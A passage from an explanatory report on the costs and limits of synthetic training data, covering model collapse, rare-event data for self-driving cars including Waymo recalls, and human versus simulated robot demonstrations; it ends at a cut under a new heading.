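Rephrasing can also help when a developer has run out of real text and would otherwise have to repeat it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model on only 0.8 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of the ideal amount. Repeating this text until the model stopped improving was as good as a single pass through 6.6 billion different tokens. Adding rewritten versions of the text raised this figure to 34.1 billion.

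Their generator was trained to write good prose, stay faithful to the source and favour material the model hadn't yet learned. The share of question-and-answer rewrites that were faithful to their source rose from 34.8% before this training to 96.1% after it. The gain depended on more than the 0.8 billion tokens, because the generator had already learned from other text and the researchers used a separate collection of tasks to decide which rewrites were useful.

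More synthetic text eventually brings diminishing returns. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, built a system called SynthLLM that extracts concepts from web documents and combines them into new mathematics questions. They fine-tuned existing models on the results and fitted the error rate to

error = B / (D₀ + D^β) + E,

where D is the number of synthetic tokens, D₀ represents what the model already knew, and E is the error that remains however much data is added.

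For an 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve predicts 73.2% accuracy on a standard set of problems after 10 billion tokens, 81.6% after 300 billion and 82.6% after a trillion. The last 700 billion tokens would add one percentage point. But the largest training run used only 4.5 billion tokens and reached 71.3%, so the predicted plateau near 300 billion is an extrapolation to almost 70 times as many tokens. The result also concerns fine-tuning in mathematics and may not apply to pre-training.

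The method used to generate questions affects when adding more of them stops helping. Qin and colleagues generated up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 documents. Rewording existing questions soon stopped improving the model, but recombining concepts still improved it at the largest dataset size.

### Model collapse

As machine-written pages fill the web, new models will increasingly learn from the output of old ones. When this happens repeatedly, models can deteriorate, which is called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error behind it: the training sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may not find the best approximation the model can represent. The next model then learns these errors too.

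Finite samples can eliminate rare cases even if every model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training set. Suppose one customer message in 1,000 is about water damage. The first model trains on 1,000 real messages, and each later model trains on 1,000 messages written by the one before. The chance that the first set contains no message about water damage is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once the topic is missing from one set, it can't return in later ones, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% by the second model and 73% by the fifth.

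In this example, each new dataset replaces the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model writing new stories to train the next. The loss on test stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

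A simple linear model explains the difference. Let e be the error from fitting the first dataset. If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same error, and after n rounds the total is n·e. If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pool in round n, so the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/n². The total error is then at most

e·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

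which never exceeds about 1.64e. After ten rounds, replacing the data gives an error of 10e, and accumulating it gives at most 1.55e. The size of the pool isn't the whole explanation. If developers discard the real data but make each synthetic set larger than the last, the error still grows without limit, although only logarithmically.

Accumulating data doesn't prevent all damage. In the same study, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses.

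Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume developers will throw away their real data, but they consider the loss of rare cases a serious risk.

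Keeping real data in the mixture may not be enough for a developer who wants the best possible model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which some harm persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. This harm resembles the error floor that a fixed share of biased data left in the simple models described earlier. In practice, the harm depends on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues saw no such deterioration after one round of training on rephrased pages, but they did see the predicted pattern with their textbook chapters.

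Work from 2026 concentrates on managing the risk of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, and that accumulating real data can mitigate it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a process that keeps all earlier examples, has a strong model label each new batch, and restarts from the same base model every round. Restarting prevents errors in one model's weights from passing directly to the next. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one round to forecast the chance that later models will lose too many rare cases, given a fixed quota of fresh real data.

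Yu and Xiong got better results by keeping old data. Their method closed 79% of the gap between repeating scarce text and having plenty of it when they kept every batch of rewrites, but only 57% when they trained on just the latest batch.

### Permission to train on the output

Text that is cheap to generate can become expensive if the developer has no right to train on it. Some providers of commercial models forbid customers to train competing models on the output. The depot's reply writer may not count as a competitor, but a general-purpose chatbot probably would. Its developer would then have to negotiate permission or use another model to generate the text.

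Synthetic data can also inherit restrictions from the material used to generate it. The persona collection used in *Human or Synthetic?* has a non-commercial licence, so the researchers planned to release their synthetic pairs under the same restriction. A company that wanted to sell a model trained on such pairs would need different personas and a new dataset. At the study's prices, remaking both sets would cost about $3,200. Discovering the problem after pre-training would be far worse, because the company might also have to repeat the training run.

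The fixed cost of synthetic text should therefore include legal review. If the review costs $2,000 (an invented figure), it adds 1.9 cents to each of the roughly 105,000 helpfulness pairs, nearly tripling their price. An open-weight generator with a permissive licence can reduce this cost. Recording which model and source material produced each example also lets the developer remove the affected examples if the terms turn out to be a problem.

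## Covering rare cases

The depot's price of $1.30 per photograph assumes that there is a damaged parcel to photograph. When the event of interest is rare, somebody first has to collect and screen a large number of ordinary recordings. If each observation costs c to collect and screen, and the event appears in a share p of them, one natural instance costs on average

c / p.

Suppose a developer of self-driving cars pays $0.02 to record and screen each frame of video, and an event appears in one frame out of 100,000. Each instance then costs $2,000 to find, and a thousand cost $2 million. Labelling adds little to the total, since even an outline that takes 90 minutes to draw costs only $18 at the $12 hourly wage used earlier.

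### Waiting, searching, staging and rendering

A company with a fleet already owns a lot of recordings. It can search them with a trigger, a quick program that flags moments such as hard braking, and have people review only what the program flags. Let t be the cost of running the trigger on one frame and v the cost of reviewing one flag. If the trigger catches a share R of the events and a share P of its flags are correct, each instance found costs

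t/(p·R) + v/P.

With t = $0.0001, R = 0.8, v = $0.50 and P = 0.05, that comes to $12.50 + $10, or $22.50. The supply is limited, though, because fifty million old frames contain about 500 of these events, and the trigger finds 400. A hard-braking trigger also misses the moments when the car should have braked and didn't, which may be the most useful ones for training the model.

The company can also stage the event on a closed track, where the sensor data is real but everyone involved knows what is about to happen. It can also build the scene in 3D and render variations. The table compares the four options using invented prices.

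| Route | Assumptions | Cost per real instance or equivalent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | $0.02 per frame, one event in 100,000 | $2,000 | Takes too long |
| Searching logs | As above | $22.50 | The logs run out |
| Staging | $6,000 a day for track and crew, 50 runs | $120 | Some events are too dangerous to stage |
| Rendering | $5,000 for the scene, 10 cents per render, 20 renders replace one real instance, 1,000 needed | $7 | Shows only what somebody modelled |

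When a case is so rare that waiting for each real instance costs $2,000, the earlier formula gives a break-even size of 5,000 / (2,000 − 2), or about 2.5, so the rendered scene pays for itself by the third instance. If a log search can find real instances at $22.50 each, the break-even size rises to about 244. A buyer should therefore compare rendering with the cheapest way to get real instances rather than with waiting. The assumption that 20 renders replace one real instance is also optimistic for a single scene, because a thousand real instances would come from many different streets.

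### The miles a car would have to drive

The best-known version of this argument is about testing. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as people. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

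n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a death along the way would mean driving further. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

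Fleets have since grown far beyond what RAND considered. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the pace it gave in an earlier update, more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July. Those miles still don't amount to the proof RAND described, because that calculation assumes no deaths and a car that stays the same. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). At 4 million miles a week, 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years.

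Even many miles of driving provide few examples of serious crashes to learn from. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%, which implies that its cars had about three. If driving cost $1 per mile (an invented figure), each of those crashes would represent $90 million of driving. Waymo's passengers pay for much of that, so the extra cost of collecting data is far lower than for a company that drives only to collect it, but three crashes are too few to train on.

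### Making danger more frequent

An engineer can make dangerous situations occur more often in a simulator, then use a method called importance sampling to correct the results for the increased frequency.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car being tested crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million trips, so a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic would need about 10 million trips to produce ten crashes. If the engineer instead makes a car cut in on half of all trips, 2,000 trips, one five-thousandth as many, would include about 1,000 cut-ins and produce about ten crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the engineer weights each crash by the real probability of a cut-in divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one per million trips,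 which matches the true rate.

In general, let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n simulated trips,

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the trips that ended in a crash.

If q(x) is zero for some situation that causes crashes, the estimate leaves those crashes out, because the simulator never produces them and reweighting cannot restore them. If cut-ins really happen on one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many trips the simulator runs. Very unequal weights are also a problem. If the car could occasionally crash on a trip without a cut-in, that crash would have a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. One such crash among the 2,000 trips would raise the estimate to about one in a thousand, and averaging this out would take many more trips. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022)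 describes one remedy, which is to mix several distributions so that the simulator concentrates on the most likely scenarios within each separate group of dangerous ones.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to motorway traffic. In the simulator, the surrounding cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At each moment, a program estimates how likely a crash is within the next second or so. When the risk is high enough, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in.

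Rarity also made that network hard to train, because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained one network on all the simulated data and another only on the dangerous moments, which left out 99.3% of the time steps. The first network made no progress, while the second learned to cause crashes.

The main experiment measured the crash rate of a simulated self-driving car over 400-metre stretches of a two-lane road. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the rate to within 30%. The number of crashes in the last row follows from the other two.

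| | Ordinary traffic | Concentrated danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per crash, before weighting | 6.3 million | 312 |
| Tests needed | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Crashes among them | about 30 | about 290 |

Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100. This is because, with unequal weights, the concentrated tests needed almost ten times as many crashes for the same precision. After weighting, the estimated rates for different types of crash agreed with those from ordinary traffic.

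Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated cars. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests in ordinary traffic.

These results cover only the movements of other vehicles on roads of different shapes. The simulation did not include weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. Feng and colleagues also left for later work the question of whether training on the near misses would make the car drive better.

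### Generated roads and real ones

Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February, which generates simulated recordings from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The model is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied collection of videos, so it can depict events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

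Engineers can change what Waymo's car does in the model's simulations, to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also rearrange the lanes, traffic lights and other road users, or set the weather or an entire scene with a written description. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the recordings that Waymo's sensors would have made. Waymo regards these conversions as its most realistic simulations because they start from actual footage. The company also spends less time waiting for rare events, because it can use ones that other people's cameras have already caught.

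At that time, Waymo had logged nearly 200 million real driverless miles and billions of simulated ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the recorded cars don't respond when Waymo's car brakes or swerves. In Waymo's simulator the other cars do respond, so the driving model can learn from the consequences of its actions. A separate AI system looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

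The February announcement includes no measurement of how much the generated scenes improve Waymo's driving. The scenes' accuracy is also hardest to check for the rarest events. Genie learned about elephants from 2D video, and Waymo trained the model to turn such knowledge into lidar readings. If no Waymo car has recorded an elephant, Waymo has no real reading to compare with the generated one.

The fleet's publicly reported failures in 2026 involved more familiar hazards. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. More pictures of floods might not have prevented this, because the car had recognised the danger but made the wrong decision. Waymo restricted driving at times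 and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent solution.

Roadworks caused more persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June.

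The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide. It later recalled all 4,488 of its cars but does not yet have a final remedy for the closed-lane problem.

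Construction zones, unlike elephants, belong on any engineer's list of scenarios. But cones, signs, lanes and traffic can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and an engineer who simulates many of them can still miss the one that confuses the car. If the fleet was still driving about 4 million miles a week, 11 incidents in 40 days work out to about one every 2 million miles. At that rate, RAND's hypothetical hundred cars would have needed about five weeks of non-stop driving to encounter one. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, since only part of the driving was on freeways.

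### Gains on rare classes

Synthetic images can be especially valuable for classes with few real examples. If a set of them is as useful as 200 photographs, it multiplies the effective sample size by 11 for a class with 20 photographs, but increases it by only 4% for a class with 5,000.

*AeroGen* (2024) describes a diffusion model that generates aerial photographs from a specified layout of objects, so the objects' positions are known in advance. Adding its pictures to the training data improved detection by 17.8% for golf courses, 14.7% for dams and 12.6% for airports. Li and colleagues report in their landmine study that the overall improvement was much smaller, 2.4% to 4.3% on three collections of aerial images. *AeroGen* cites the three classes as examples of large gains, so other rare classes probably gained less.

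In the landmine study, one of the two detectors, RF-DETR, did best with real images alone. Landmines are hard to photograph because access to minefields is restricted and surveys are expensive, but a shortage of real data doesn't guarantee that synthetic data will help. As with machine labels, a buyer should check the result for each rare class separately.

### Correcting for the extra examples

When rare cases are cheap to render, they often make up a far larger share of the training set than they do of real cases. Suppose half of the pictures used to train the parcel detector show damage, although only one parcel in a thousand on the belt is damaged. The detector will then greatly overestimate the chance of damage, because damage was common in its training set.

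The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a parcel is damaged are the odds before anyone looks at the picture, multiplied by how many times likelier such a picture is for a damaged parcel than for an intact one. Oversampling changes only the first factor. If τ is the share of damaged parcels in training and π the share on the belt, then

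true odds = detector's odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [τ/(1 − τ)].

With τ = 50% and π = 0.1%, the correction multiplies the odds by about 0.001. An output of 90% means odds of 9, which become 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. About one in 112 parcels with that output is actually damaged.

The depot may still want to inspect parcels that are probably undamaged. If missing a damaged parcel costs $100 and an inspection costs 50 cents, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage exceeds 0.5%, which corresponds to an uncorrected output of about 83%. The correction doesn't change which parcels look most suspicious, so it matters only when the depot chooses a threshold or uses the output as a probability. If the real share of damaged parcels doubles before Christmas, the corrected odds double too, but the depot has to count real parcels to detect the change.

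The formula assumes that the training pictures within each class resemble those from the belt. This assumption fails if all the damaged parcels are renders and all the intact ones are photographs. The detector can then score perfectly in training by learning to tell renders from photographs, and rescaling won't fix this. The depot should render intact parcels as well and include whatever real photographs of damage it has.

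### Estimating what is still missing

A simulator produces only situations that somebody specified or that a generator learned from its own data, so simulated examples can't reveal how much is missing from both. Real observations can, with the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If N observations include N₁ types that occurred exactly once, then

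chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ N₁/N.

To see why, suppose we set aside one observation and check whether its type occurs among the rest. The type will be missing exactly when it was observed only once. If we repeat this for every observation, a share N₁/N of them will be of a new type.

Suppose the depot sorts 2,000 photographs of damaged parcels by the kind of damage, and 30 kinds appear only once. About 1.5% of future damaged parcels will then show a kind the depot has never recorded, so it will see about 67 damaged parcels, on average, to find the next new kind. If one parcel in a thousand is damaged, the depot will have to screen about 67,000 parcels. At 2 cents each to photograph and screen, this will cost roughly $1,300, a figure the depot can use to decide whether to keep looking.

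Only real examples belong in the count. If an engineer rendered each of the 30 rare kinds a thousand times and added the renders to the photographs, the estimate would drop to zero, but kinds of damage missing from the photographs would still arrive on the belt just as often. Counting related events separately can also make the estimate too low. Treating the seven Waymo cars on 18 May as seven observations would make this type of failure look well covered, even though all seven cases came from one day in one region. The estimate also depends on how finely the depot divides damage into kinds, and it applies only while the parcels come from the same sources.

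You can't tell from the estimate what the missing kinds are or how much harm they would do. A 1.5% share might be all harmless scuffs, or it might include a leaking bottle of acid.

Real data is also needed to show how often each case occurs, which depends on the driving system as well as its surroundings. Over the distance Waymo's cars covered, human drivers would have been involved in about 1,024 crashes with injuries, including 169 rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were involved in about 183, including 88 rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions therefore made up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers, mainly because Waymo's cars avoided most other types of crash. An engineer who set the mix of simulated crashes from human records would give rear-end collisions too little weight. The human figures also exclude freeways, so they can't be used to estimate how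 often a car will meet a closed freeway lane.

The same applies to severity. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The company has to request police reports to identify the serious injuries. A simulator can calculate the speed of an impact, but people need data from real crashes to learn how often an impact at that speed injures a passenger or a pedestrian.

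## Data that still has to be collected

As with crash injuries, people still have to collect data for robots that handle objects, models trained on medical or financial records, and models that have to keep up with customers' changing tastes. Better measurement could eventually let synthetic data replace more of what people collect for robots. But information about new patients or new tastes doesn't exist yet when a generator is trained, so people will have to keep collecting it.

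### Showing a robot what to do

Suppose the depot wants a robot to take damaged parcels off the belt and repack them. The model that controls the robot, called a policy, learns from recordings of the task (demonstrations). In remote operation, a person moves the robot with controls while a computer records its camera images and joint positions. The policy learns to predict the next movement from the images.

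Recordings of a robot controlled by a human operator suit that robot because the robot itself made every movement, as Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). But each hour of recording requires both a robot and an operator, the operator often can't feel the object the robot is handling, and much of the data is useless for training.

People can also do the job themselves while a device records them. The equipment costs in the table come from *AoE*, a 2026 workshop paper, except for the simulation row.

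| Method | Equipment per person | What the data lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | Over $50,000 | The feel of the object, and a natural working speed |
| Handheld gripper with a camera | $300 to $800 | The use of separate fingers |
| Headset or motion-capture gloves | Over $2,000 | The movements of a robot's own body |
| Phone or small camera on a mount | Under $20 | Forces, touch and robot movements |
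| Existing video | Free | The same, plus a steady viewpoint |
| Simulation | Software and computing | Real friction, softness and appearance |

The $20 covers the mount but not the phone. *AoE* rates the phone method four out of five for data quality, compared with five for remote operation and one for existing video. The researchers developed the phone method themselves, so another team might rate it lower. Remote operation can cost less than the table shows. *HumanScale* (2026) puts the price of a station of ALOHA, a low-cost design, at about $20,000.

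The cost of demonstrations depends on working speed as well as equipment. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), remote operation took two people and produced 14 minutes of demonstrations, or 38 episodes, per person-hour. One person filming their own hands produced 45 minutes, or 214 episodes, in an hour. At $20 an hour, the wage of the depot's labellers, the labour for each episode would cost 53 cents by remote operation and 9 cents by filming.

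How much faster it is to film people than to operate a robot remotely depends on the task. In *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that involve walking, such as carrying a pillow to a bed. An episode took 62.1 seconds by remote operation and 39.7 seconds when a person did the task directly, so filming was only 1.6 times as fast.

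Simulation uses the least human time. For *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), researchers filmed one demonstration and scanned the scene, which took about a minute. A graphics processor then reconstructed the objects, added similar ones and generated 2,000 simulated episodes, all in about two and a half hours. An operator would need two hours to collect 150 real episodes.

### What a usable hour costs

China has large centres where workers operate robots all day to produce training data. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a newsletter article from July 2026, estimates their costs from what the robot maker AgiBot has disclosed. A visitor to AgiBot's centre saw one station record about 200 clips in a day, or 36 minutes of data at an average of 10.7 seconds per clip. But the centre's total output over nine months implies an average of 6.6 minutes per robot per day, presumably because many robots were idle,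 broken or waiting for a new scene.

An executive at the retailer JD.com gave a more favourable figure, saying that remote operation used to yield one usable hour from an eight-hour shift, according to 张 (2026), in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包*. The table applies the newsletter's other assumptions to all three figures: wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour (20 yuan is about $3) and a robot that costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years.

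| Usable recording per robot per day | Wages per usable hour | Robot per usable hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 168–208 yuan | 281 yuan | about 450–490 yuan |
| 36 minutes | 265–416 yuan | 473 yuan | about 740–890 yuan |
| 6.6 minutes | 1,431–2,244 yuan | 2,555 yuan | about 3,990–4,800 yuan |

Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of this data, so a centre with many idle robots loses money on every sale. The totals also leave out premises, labelling and quality checks. The lowest rate is the least certain, because it relies on a round figure of one million clips that AgiBot gave a reporter. If AgiBot had recorded more clips than that, each hour cost less.

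Data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). One clothing factory pays its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera while they sew. The data company Mifeng pays people at home 20 yuan per hour of usable footage, or up to 45 with bonuses, but charges them 19 to 39 yuan a day for the equipment. At the basic rate, it takes about one to two hours of usable footage a day to cover that charge.

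Preparing footage for training costs more than filming it. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. The total, 600 to 800 yuan, is about the same as for an hour of remote operation at a busy station. The footage that sells for 100 to 300 yuan has probably had much less preparation. Rejected footage raises the cost further, and Objectways, a labelling company, finds that only about half of the footage it receives meets its standards, according to Humanoid.guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*.

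### Learning from human hands

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested how much a robot can learn from human video. They trained a policy for the chipmaker NVIDIA in three stages:

1. The policy learned from 20,854 hours of video filmed by people at work and at home. Software estimated the position of each hand and converted it into joint angles for a robot hand.
2. It then learned from about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of remote operation. The people and the robot did the same kinds of tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras.
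3. Finally, it learned each test task from 100 remote-operated demonstrations, or 20 for rolling up a shirt.

The tests included unscrewing bottle caps and drawing liquid into a syringe. According to the project web page for NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), the average success rate was 54% higher with the first two stages than without them. In a separate experiment without the second stage, the average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

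Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the policy predicted hand movements in new human videos. The error followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln D,

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, so the unit must be thousands of hours. Each doubling reduces L by about 0.002. The first doubling, from 1,000 to 2,000 hours, takes 1,000 more hours, while going from 20,000 to 40,000 takes 20,000. At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, those 20,000 hours would cost roughly $300,000 to $900,000. The line must also flatten eventually, because it would reach an error of zero at about 3 million hours.

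Developers are already collecting data on that scale. 易 reports that JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video within two years, and that NVIDIA has since used more than 400,000 hours for its GR00T 2 model. Average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

The small robot dataset was essential for learning new tasks quickly. Given one robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones, the policy scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Policies trained without the large video collection, or without the matched recordings, failed. For the depot, this suggests filming staff as they repack parcels, but still paying someone to operate the robot for a few hours.

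Generalist, a robotics company, relies even more heavily on human data. It trained its GEN-1 model, announced in April 2026, on more than 500,000 hours of data recorded by people wearing low-cost devices. This first stage used no robot data. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
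| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are the company's own results for tasks it chose, and it acknowledges that other tasks don't reach 99%. GEN-1 also had new training methods and more computing power, so the extra data explains only part of its improvement over GEN-0. A later model can learn simple, short tasks from one example without any change to its weights, according to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

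Recording 500,000 hours by remote operation would take 1,000 robots more than two years at 36 minutes per robot per day, and about 12 years at AgiBot's average rate. A buyer who can license a model like GEN-1 avoids nearly all of that data collection. An hour of robot data costs less than $1,000 even at the newsletter's highest estimate, although the depot would also need to buy a robot.

Video of people doing a task can sometimes replace data collected by operating the robot remotely. In *EgoLoAF* (2026), a humanoid robot trained on human demonstrations of four tasks scored 73.1, while one trained on the same number of frames from remote operation scored 74.4. But only the first received information about how hands and objects interact, so the two sources may not be equally good.

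### Simulated demonstrations

*MolmoB0T* (2026) generated its simulated data in more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes. A program placed objects in them and varied the lighting, surfaces, friction, weight and camera position. A scripted planner then tried different grasps until one worked. The data included some failed grasps along with the successful retries, so that the policy could learn to recover from mistakes.

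The researchers made 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and used no real robot data. On a real robot, the policy picked up objects and put them in the right place in 79.2% of 120 trials. A leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data succeeded in 39.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to their data, but a second policy with an older design, trained on the simulated data, reached only 46.5%. The design of the main policy therefore matters at least as much as the source of its data. On real doors, the robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

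The quality of simulated demonstrations can matter more than the number of human demonstrations used to generate them. *SimScale* (2026) describes a system that built its training data from 10 digital objects and one human demonstration. On real objects, it did better on average than other simulation methods that used 40 digital objects and 120 human demonstrations.

Simulation and human video also make up for each other's weaknesses. A simulated robot makes movements that the real one can copy, but the scene looks artificial. Human video supplies real scenes, though the body in them is a person's instead of a robot's. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, trained one policy on 500 demonstrations of each kind per task. They kept the part that had learned to interpret real scenes and the part that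 had learned to move a robot, then fine-tuned the result on 80 real robot episodes.

In unfamiliar scenes, this policy succeeded in 62.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for a policy trained on the 80 real episodes alone. This comparison favors the mixture, because collecting the extra data took more than twice as long as collecting the real episodes. In a fairer test, the researchers kept the total collection time the same and spent half of the robot time on filming people, while the simulator ran in parallel. The combination still beat the best single additional source by 35 percentage points.

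### Why contact is hard to simulate

When two objects touch, small errors can change the outcome completely. Suppose the robot holds a parcel of mass m between two flat pads, each pressing with force N. Friction at each pad can support at most μN, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip, so the robot can lift the parcel only if

2μN ≥ mg,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 2-kilogram parcel and μ = 0.5, each pad must press with about 20 newtons. If the real cardboard is dusty and μ is only 0.3, the pads need about 33 newtons, and a robot that learned to use 20 will drop the parcel.

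Varying the friction at random helps only if one grip works for the whole range. To handle values down to μ = 0.2, the robot would have to press with 49 newtons every time. If the carton collapses at 40 newtons (an invented figure), no fixed grip is safe, and the robot has to detect when the parcel slips and adjust. Training that skill in a simulator requires realistic touch-sensor readings. A plastic cup or a block of wood can usually withstand a firm grip, which may be one reason that picking up rigid objects transfers so well.

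Hard surfaces are also difficult to simulate, because a small error in position causes a large error in force. If a surface pushes back with 100 newtons for each millimetre of compression, an error of a tenth of a millimetre changes the force by 10 newtons. Soft materials are difficult for a different reason. A crumpled padded envelope can take countless shapes, and each depends on how the material stretches and bends. *FetchMan* (2026) notes that tasks involving a lot of contact need very precise physics, and that combining this precision with a wide variety of scenes is harder still.

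Human video shows how real objects behave but doesn't record how hard the hand presses. Shi and colleagues found that walking routes, ways of approaching an object and the order of steps in a task transferred well from people to a humanoid robot. Precise hand rotation did not, because the policy couldn't reliably infer from the images how the gripper should turn. Tasks with more handling therefore needed a larger share of robot data, while tasks with more walking benefited from more human data.

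Filming human demonstrations in more places also helped. With 100 robot demonstrations alone, the robot scored 57.5% in an unfamiliar place. Adding 300 human demonstrations filmed in three places raised the score to 82.5%, while the same number filmed in fewer places helped less.

For robots, the main obstacle is the current cost. Friction, stiffness and pressure can all be measured and then used in a simulator. Gloves that record pressure would make human demonstrations more informative, and shared collections of material measurements would mean that each developer doesn't have to test materials such as cardboard. The chief executive of Mifeng, which sells real recordings, told 张 that they may become cheaper than simulated ones as equipment goes into mass production. The company still expects to need data from real robots for the later stages of training.

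Nobody knows how much data would be enough for a robot that can work anywhere. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, called the present approach "very unproven" in an article on Scroll.in. The depot needs much less data because its robot will work at one belt.

### Records about people

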